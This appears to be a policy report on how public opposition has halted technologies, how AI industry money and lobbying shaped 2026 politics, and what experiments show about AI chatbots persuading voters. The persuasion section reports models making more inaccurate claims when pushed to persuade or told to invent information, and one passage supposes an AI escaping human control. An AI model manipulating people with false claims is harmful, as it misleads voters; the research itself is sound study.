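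Italians began protesting at proposed nuclear sites in the late 1970s, and a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, effectively ended the country's nuclear programme. A later government tried to revive it, but in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94% of those voting rejected the plan. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law preparing for a return to nuclear power. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law approves no plants or sites and gives the government 12 months to write the detailed rules. Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that about 55% of Italians support new types of reactor, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. The government's reasons include the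 electricity that data centres may need, so AI is one reason Italy is reversing the halt that voters imposed in 1987.

The United States is the case most likely to mislead, because reactor orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is often said to have ended reactor building there. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the accident. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing far more than planned. Opponents contributed, because their lawsuits and the stricter safety rules they fought for caused some delays, but nobody can say how much of the fall in orders they caused.

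### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In late 1996, shipments of American soy that mixed genetically modified (GM) and ordinary beans reached Europe. That March, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably caused a fatal illness in people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. Environmental groups campaigned against GM food, and many consumers no longer trusted officials who told them it was harmless.

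Two British supermarket chains began selling a labelled purée made from GM tomatoes in 1996, and it sold well. But by the end of 1999 the big chains had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, though no law required them to. A retailer could change suppliers within months and lost little by doing so, since the first GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies.

The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five national governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM food. Opponents needed two or three years to get the halt, which lasted more than five. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

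Approvals had resumed by then, but GM farming never really recovered. The chemical company BASF waited from 1996 to 2010 for permission to grow Amflora, a potato that makes starch for industry, and withdrew it less than two years later. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban GM crops on their own territory even if the EU has approved them, and 17 countries quickly did so. European farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize that the EU approved in 1998. Opponents largely kept the technology out of European fields, but livestock there eat large quantities of imported GM soy, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat, milk or eggs.

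The EU is now relaxing the rules for newer techniques. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted a regulation on gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201. Plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have verified them. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the GM rules, and countries can still ban their cultivation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. The regulation applies from 17 July 2028, and the existing law covers all these plants until then, according to the European Commission. That law dates from 2001, so its strict treatment of simple gene edits will have lasted 27 years.

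### The American supersonic airliner

In the early 1960s President Kennedy's administration offered to pay 75% of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner to compete with the British and French Concorde. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom along its whole route. To find out how much noise people would tolerate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, beginning in February 1964. It had chosen a city where many people worked in aviation and the chamber of commerce welcomed the tests. Even so, the FAA stopped early after complaints about damage, and by then about a quarter of residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the booms.

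William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. By 1970 conservation groups had allied with opponents of government spending, while well-known economists questioned why taxpayers should fund a supersonic aircraft that airlines doubted would be profitable. Scientists also warned that it could damage the ozone layer. These groups disagreed about many other issues, but they could all support a vote against funding the aircraft.

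In March 1971 the House voted narrowly to end funding for the airliner, and the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46. An attempt to revive the project failed in May. It had taken opponents four years to stop it. Their task was easier because the project needed new money every year, so they only had to persuade Congress to stop paying. President Nixon wanted the airliner, but he could not use a veto to restore funding that Congress had refused to provide.

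Supporters had warned that the United States would lose the market to its rivals, but the market turned out to be very small. Europe and the Soviet Union both put supersonic airliners into service. The Soviet one stopped carrying passengers in 1978. Airlines had held options on 74 Concordes, but the manufacturers built only 20, including prototypes, and Concorde last flew passengers in 2003.

### Police facial recognition

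Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known people. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union published documents showing that Amazon was marketing its version to police. Less than a year later San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its police and other city agencies from using it. Boston and Portland followed in 2020. By then, researchers had found that some facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and millions of people had protested against the police after the murder of George Floyd.

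New Orleans passed its ban in December of that year. Its police department had hidden its use of facial recognition from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group. From July 2021, local police in Virginia needed the legislature's approval to use the technology, but the state police were exempt (EPIC, *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition*, 2021).

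Then violent crime rose. New Orleans recorded 67% more homicides over two years than in the two before, according to Carrier Management (2022). Virginia dropped its prohibition in July 2022, a year after it began. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) points to lobbying by the software's developers as well as crime. The same month, the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to allow facial recognition for investigating 39 violent crimes, with a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). The total ban had lasted 19 months. California legislators let a temporary ban on the software in police body cameras expire at the end of 2022, according to CPO Magazine. Boston and several other cities kept their bans.

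### Conditions the cases share

| Case | From organised opposition to halt | Who acted | What else helped | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Austria | About 2 years (1976–1978) | Voters, then parliament | Hydropower, coal, dislike of Kreisky | Yes |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 25 years to an agreement, 48 to the last closure | Governments of opposing parties | Chernobyl, Fukushima, other sources of power | Yes, after a reversal in 2010 |
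| Nuclear power, Sweden | About 7 years (1973–1980) | Voters, then parliament | Three Mile Island | No, parliament lifted it in 2010 |
| Nuclear power, Italy | About 10 years (1977–1987) | Voters | Chernobyl, imported power | For 39 years, though no new plant has approval |
| New reactors, United States | Unclear | Utilities | Slower demand, high costs | About 30 years |
| GM crops, EU | 2–3 years (1996–1999) | Supermarkets and governments | Mad cow disease, little benefit to shoppers | Approvals resumed in 2004, but farmers grow very little |
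| Supersonic airliner, United States | 4 years (1967–1971) | Congress | Poor economics, fears for the ozone layer | Yes |
| Police facial recognition, US cities and states | 1–3 years (2018–2021) | City councils and legislatures | Protests against police violence | In some cities; New Orleans and Virginia retreated by 2022 |

(The starting dates are approximate, because movements rarely begin on a particular day.)

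Several of these technologies depended on a few large, visible sites or projects. A reactor gives protesters somewhere to gather, and the airliner was a single programme with one main contractor. Most also needed public money or a licence, so delay helped their opponents. A crop cannot be planted without approval and an airliner cannot be built without funding, whereas people who want a new law have to win at every stage.

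Substitutes made these technologies easier to stop. Austrians had hydropower and coal, travellers had ordinary jets, and shoppers had food without GM ingredients. The economics were often weak before opposition began, most obviously for the supersonic airliner and American reactors. The harms and risks also often fell on particular people, such as those living under a flight path or next to a reactor, who had a strong reason to organise. GM food was an exception, since worry about it was spread across almost all consumers.

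The stage of development also mattered. Opponents stopped Zwentendorf and the airliner within four years because neither had started service, whereas Germany and Sweden had to replace plants that were already supplying homes and factories.

### Technologies that spread anyway

A list of halted technologies makes public opposition look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the campaigns that failed. For example, English textile workers, very few of whom could vote, began smashing machines in 1811. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death the following year, and the mills kept mechanising.

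France is a closer comparison, because opponents there faced the same technology as in Germany. Its reactors were just as visible, needed licences and worried people living nearby. In 1977, tens of thousands of people marched against one at Creys-Malville, where a protester died in clashes with police. France still built more than fifty reactors, so visible sites and local anger are not enough to stop a technology. The country had little coal, oil or gas to use instead, a state-owned utility ran the programme, and opponents had no referendum in which they could stop it.

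Brazil had the same dispute over GM crops as Europe but ended up approving them, because a ban is hard to enforce on something that is profitable and easy to copy. A court blocked GM soy in 1998, but farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina because it saved them money. By 2003 so much of the harvest was GM that the government allowed its sale, and a 2005 law made approval routine.

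Nobody has a complete list of technologies that people organised against, so we can't calculate how often opposition succeeds. Eight halts and three failed attempts, all chosen because they are well known, can't show how much each condition matters. But the failed attempts suggest that economics and substitutes matter more than the size of the protests.

### How well AI fits

Data centres meet most of the conditions. They are large and easy to find, they need planning permission and a connection to the power grid, and many receive tax breaks. Neighbours bear many of the burdens. A town that refuses one can usually keep using AI run elsewhere, much as Europeans refused to grow GM soy but kept feeding it to their animals. These conditions help explain why local voters have been so willing to limit data centres. Data centres fit the economic condition poorly, since developers are still eager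 to build them.

AI models fit this pattern much less well. A US developer needs no federal licence to train or release one, so delay favours the developer. Private investors pay for most of the work, so Congress can't end it by withholding money, the way it ended the airliner. Many of the possible harms are spread thinly across many people or lie in the future. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, and regulators would have roughly as much trouble finding the copies as Brazilian officials had finding smuggled soybeans.

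Training the most advanced models is easier to control. Only a handful of companies can do it, and they need enormous clusters of chips that a government can locate. Requiring a licence for training runs above a certain size would make AI more like nuclear power, because developers would need approval before they started. A ban on superintelligence would also stop something that nobody yet relies on, which was an advantage for the airliner's opponents. Withdrawing models that businesses already use would be more like closing Germany's reactors.

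Weak economics could still help opponents later. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would have less money for new projects and local politicians would have less to lose by refusing them. Campaigners might then quickly succeed after years of failure and get more credit than they deserved, as happened with American reactors.

A halt to AI might not last, however. Police in New Orleans could resume using facial recognition as soon as the rules changed, because the software was still on sale. Sweden, by contrast, needs decades and billions of euros to replace the reactors it closed. Stopping a training run is more like the police ban, because the developer keeps the chips, the staff and the partly trained model, and can carry on once the public starts to worry about something else. Companies would need longer to build the data centres that a construction limit had blocked, so limits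 on construction may outlast limits on training.

The halts also applied only within the country, state or city that imposed them. This was enough for sonic booms, because Americans did not hear Concordes flying over other countries. Austria's halt to nuclear power has protected Austrians less, because radiation from a serious accident at a Czech or Slovak reactor could reach them. A national ban can deal with a data centre's noise or water use, but an AI system that escapes human control in one country could do harm in all the others.

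## Industry money and lobbying

Delay helps AI developers because they can keep building models while legislators argue, whereas it helped the opponents of the supersonic airliner. AI companies and their investors can delay legislation by lobbying and funding election campaigns. They tend to do best on questions that few voters follow.

### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted because most voters took no interest in them. He attributed this to managers' lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, "not campaign donations". Executive pay was an exception because the public was angry about it. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of the same book, gives the general rule that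 business power falls as salience rises.

Suppose a legislature is drafting a rule on safety tests for AI models. Few members can tell whether a proposed test is feasible, so their staff ask the companies, whose lobbyists already know the staff and have suggested wording ready. Reporters rely on the same company experts. Companies that dislike the rule can ask for more time to study it, and such requests rarely make the news. All of this can happen without threats or bribes. Once voters are paying attention, a legislator who defers to a company may have to defend that choice in public, and the company's critics are heard more easily.

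In AI politics, data centres attract much more public attention than models, which mostly get little. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people how important they considered 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Salience can also change through deliberate effort, and Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, treat it as something that firms and their opponents fight over.

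### What campaign money can buy

Candidates who raise more money win more often, partly because donors like to give to likely winners. To control for this, Steven Levitt (1994) compared US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars added at most about a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as mail and canvassing, and estimated that its average persuasive effect in general elections was zero. Campaigns did sometimes persuade people in primaries and ballot measure contests, where voters can't simply follow their party. The experiments provide much less evidence about television advertising, where super PACs spend much of their money.

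Donations also seem to buy few votes in Congress. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and legislators' votes, and about three-quarters of the results showed either no reliable effect or one in the wrong direction. Donations buy access more easily. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings, and randomly varied whether the request described the attendees as donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when it did.

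These studies support Culpepper's view that donations matter less than lobbying, although a donation can help a lobbyist get a meeting. They provide less evidence about the effect of threats, because when a legislator drops a bill that might provoke a super PAC attack, there is no vote for researchers to count.

### Two networks funded by AI wealth

A *super PAC* is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks, each with a Democratic and a Republican arm, dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben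 Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm and gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless there are adequate federal ones. Scripps News reports that its nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not go towards elections. But money for public education on AI policy can free other donations for campaigns, so the restriction matters less than it appears.

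Both networks also have nonprofits that can keep donors' names secret. Leading the Future's is called Build American AI, according to HR NEWS (2026).

Estimates of what the networks spent differ mainly because they cover different things:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whole campaign | at least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Public First, whole campaign, by its own count | more than $63 million | NDTV Profit |
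| All AI super PACs, House and Senate races | $79 million | Stan |
| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future, general election to 26 October | $7.4 million | HR NEWS |
| Leading the Future, whole general election | about $10 million | Stan |

The first two figures add up to $117 million, far more than the $79 million in the third row. The networks' totals probably include races for state office and advertising that doesn't name a candidate.

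These sums were large for a single issue but small for a US election. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so the AI super PACs accounted for about 2% of that total. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the midterms.

### Why win rates say little

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85%), with two races not yet called, and that 10 of Public First's 17 did (59%). But Leading the Future supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had no particular record on AI.

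A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 of the 48 to win, or 88%, even if its money has no effect.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

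Public First's lower win rate doesn't prove that its money was less effective, because it supported several Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Its best-known winner, Scott Wiener, ran for a San Francisco seat that was safe for a Democrat, so his victory is weak evidence that the money helped.

Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

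### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. He ran for Congress in the 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan from which Jerry Nadler was retiring. Bores wanted independent safety testing of leading models and a possible kill switch. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target, although he was not close to being the frontrunner (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

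The Leading the Future network spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's own backers, co-founded Palantir.

The attack also brought in money for Bores. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, while Transformer attributes more than $13 million to its Democratic arm. A group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen spent another $3.3 million, and one backed by AI workers and people connected to the AI safety movement spent $2.5 million. Altogether, groups that favour AI safety rules spent about $19 million supporting him.

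Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher, had worked for Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed at least $10 million to help Lasher. Outside spending totaled about $19 million for Bores and about $18 million against him or for Lasher. Lasher won on 23 June by about 39% to 35%.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but its spending may not have caused his defeat. His odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% when the network entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll, and the gap was four points or less in every May poll. Bores says the attacks made AI a bigger issue and helped him. It is equally hard to show that the $19 million spent to support him helped, since much of it arrived late and he lost.

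Lasher had campaigned for a national moratorium on building data centres, and on election night he told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from "either of you". Leading the Future issued a statement describing its priorities without boasting.

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that they would be punished for regulating AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show them that they would have help. A legislator watching this race could reasonably have believed both messages.

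### The retreat from the general election

Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested the biggest spending might still be ahead. That spending mostly did not happen. According to Sledge, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election by then. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

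The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports a different explanation from Leading the Future, which considered primaries a better use of money because advertising there could make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. Kalla and Broockman's research supports that reasoning, so unpopularity may not be the whole explanation.

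But the donors were uneasy too. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from the group in October. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future often avoided the subject of AI in its advertising. One of its first advertisements promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such advertising can help elect a friendly legislator without making voters think about AI, which suits a lobby that does better when the issue gets little public attention.

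### Fairshake's example

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method of raising a very large sum, attacking a few opponents and rewarding allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, then a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto. He lost, and Fairshake took credit. Congress later passed a law that helped promote stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar.

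In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, more than it had spent to defeat him in 2024, but he won. Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, whereas the whole country swung towards the Democrats in 2026. Fairshake's reputation therefore rested partly on having chosen an opponent in 2024 who was already in trouble.

A super PAC can benefit from even an undeserved reputation, because legislators who fear it may change their position before it spends anything. White argues that fear gave Fairshake much of its influence in Congress and that the midterms reduced it. There were already signs of this in September, when Democratic opposition stopped the industry's main bill in the Senate, as CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* reports, while Fairshake still had money left to punish the Democrats.

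AI was always harder to promote this way than crypto. As Weigel notes, only a small minority of Americans own crypto, so most voters had little reason to care what Congress did about it. Many more people have a data centre planned nearby or worry about what AI will do to their job.

### Lobbying between elections

Lobbying costs much less than campaigning. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each, which together is less than Leading the Future spent on defeating Bores. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, and Meta lobbies on many besides AI. State lobbying and much of what companies spend on research and public relations are not included.

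Lobbyists for the status quo also have an easier job, because they can defeat a bill by blocking it at any one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

### California's two bills

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature in February 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it in August, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

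Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. In between, a group of academic experts he convened recommended more transparency.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and public |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
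| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The companies that opposed SB 1047 gained a year's delay and a much weaker law. Newsom couldn't run for governor again, so Californians had no direct way to punish him for vetoing the bill.

However, lobbying may not explain the veto. Some prominent opponents had no AI company to protect, including Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and many academics who worried about the bill's effect on open research. Newsom's objection was also reasonable, since a small model connected to a power grid could do more damage than a large one that writes essays.

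### Europe's postponement and Britain's missing bill

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay. The delay became law in July 2026 and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

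The Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, while the postponement took eight. The postponement was a far simpler text, and everyone knew the original deadline was about to pass.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready, which was true. Company employees fill many of the seats on the committees that write those standards, because few other people have the knowledge or the time. Nobody has shown that they stalled on purpose. But when a law depends on companies' expertise, slow work by their experts can justify the delay that companies want. European voters cannot respond at the ballot box until 2029. (The delay doesn't cover the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.)

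In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in weaker language. By September 2026 the government still did not list such a bill among its AI plans. Yet in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, 72% of people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

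Industry pressure is only one possible reason for the missing bill. Ministers also wanted investment and didn't want to fall out with the Trump administration. These reasons are hard to tell apart because no member of Parliament has to vote against a bill that never appears.

### Interests and knowledge on both sides

Both camps in the AI funding fight have money at stake, though each can present its position as a matter of principle. The investors behind Leading the Future gain if AI companies face fewer rules. Anthropic could gain from rules that it already largely follows and that would cost its competitors more. These financial interests don't show that either position is insincere or wrong, but a legislator should discount advice from both.

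An essay from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, compares campaign spending to a tug of war in which the two sides mostly cancel each other out. Spending in the Bores race looked much like that. But the spending cancels out only on issues where the donors disagree, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Both groups of donors would probably oppose a proposal that threatened them both, such as a long halt to training new models, and its supporters would probably have no funder of similar size.

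The essay also calls lobbyists perhaps the most important source of information in many policy debates. AI companies make the same case for themselves, and they have a point, because they know what their models can do, which tests are practical and how their safeguards fail. A legislature that refused to listen to them would write worse rules. But legislators can't easily check what a lobbyist tells them or notice what the lobbyist left out, which is another reason to require incident reports and independent audits.

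## Persuasion and forged opinion produced by AI

AI systems can try to persuade millions of voters at once, far more people than the few hundred legislators a lobbyist can talk to. They can also pretend to be voters, through invented social media users, survey answers or letters, which misleads officials about public opinion without changing it.

In the thermostatic model, persuasion changes P∗, the policy people prefer, and forgery distorts officials' estimate of R, the gap between that policy and the one in force. Forgery mostly damages adaptation, because politicians who try to follow public opinion end up following a false signal. It damages selection less, because invented people can't vote. Persuasion can affect adaptation, selection and ballot measures.

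### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

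A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. An earlier version was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which is how many people had expected AI to persuade, added less than half a point to the shift in opinion. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The adjustments that developers make after the main training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o of similar size were 3.5 points apart. The most effective tactic was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

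The models became less accurate as they made more claims. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to invent information made more false claims without changing more minds.

The researchers also took a model small enough to run on a laptop and had it give whichever of a dozen possible replies a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the earlier GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest AI companies therefore can't prevent other people from building a persuasive chatbot.

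### Candidates and ballot measures

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI could persuade voters. Fabio Giglietto's website lists four experiments from the paper, on the 2024 US presidential election, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations lasted three to five rounds.

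*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the US presidential election with more than 2,000 American participants. In about six minutes, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of the television-era campaign advertisements tested in earlier research. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to Fabio Giglietto's website.

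Scientific American reports that the largest shift was in a group of 500 people, apparently the Massachusetts sample. If so, voters were easier to persuade about an unfamiliar proposal than about Donald Trump, whom most Americans had formed an opinion of years before. A ballot measure on testing AI models would be closer to the Massachusetts case.

Nature Asia points out that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. It also quotes communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". One side's voters may therefore hear more false claims even if nobody intends it.

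Some experiments have found no special advantage for chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 participants in which talking with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage was no more persuasive than watching a 30-to-60-second campaign video. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The choice of model and its instructions may partly explain why results differ between experiments.

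### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had strong reasons to win. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

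| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

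The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting it to human speed and length cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and removed its lead over the coached debaters. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

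In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. This is better evidence than an attitude rating because people gave up real money, but the amounts were very small.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants in the first three experiments again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. If the AI's effect had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month of the 2025 experiments, almost nothing would have remained. Most of the effect may therefore disappear quickly while a small part lasts much longer.

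None of these experiments concentrated on AI policy. The closest is *DeliberationBench* (2026), in which each participant discussed one of twelve policy topics with a chatbot. Six of the topics were about how chatbots should interact with people. The paper compares the changes in participants' views with changes in earlier deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens discuss an issue in depth. But the chatbot was a discussion partner, so the experiment can't show whether an AI system could talk people out of supporting regulation. Participants who discussed AI were also using it, and a pleasant chat might have made them worry less about AI whatever the chatbot argued. This is one reason the experiment needed a control group.

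### From the laboratory to the electorate

The average effect of a persuasion campaign on the whole electorate is roughly:

effect on each person × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts − the same product for the other side

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent AI text messages to more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports a similar rate for the firm Vector Political, which had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. Far more people choose to consult a chatbot. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American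 Voters* cites surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans use one to learn about elections.

| Example | Effect (points) | Share reached | Share that lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts, a month later | 3.9 | 0.9% | one third | 0.01 |
| A biased chatbot that 15% of voters consult, a month later | 3.9 | 15% | one third | 0.2 |
| The strongest AI in conversation with half of all voters, ten months later | 12.9 | 50% | 15% | 0.95 |
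| The same, while opponents reach 40% of voters equally well | 12.9 | 50% against 40% | 15% | 0.19 |

(The 50% and 40% are invented. The 3.9 points come from likely Trump voters, so applying them to everyone is crude.)

These small numbers fit Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact persuades almost nobody in general elections. In most AI experiments, researchers paid people to read and reply for several minutes. Campaigns have to find people who will do this unpaid, by text message. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns described texting to Javaid as one of the "channels that people already hate".

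A shift of 0.2 points in average preference doesn't translate directly into votes. But the margin in southern Minnesota in November was about a tenth of a percentage point, so a small effect could decide a very close race.

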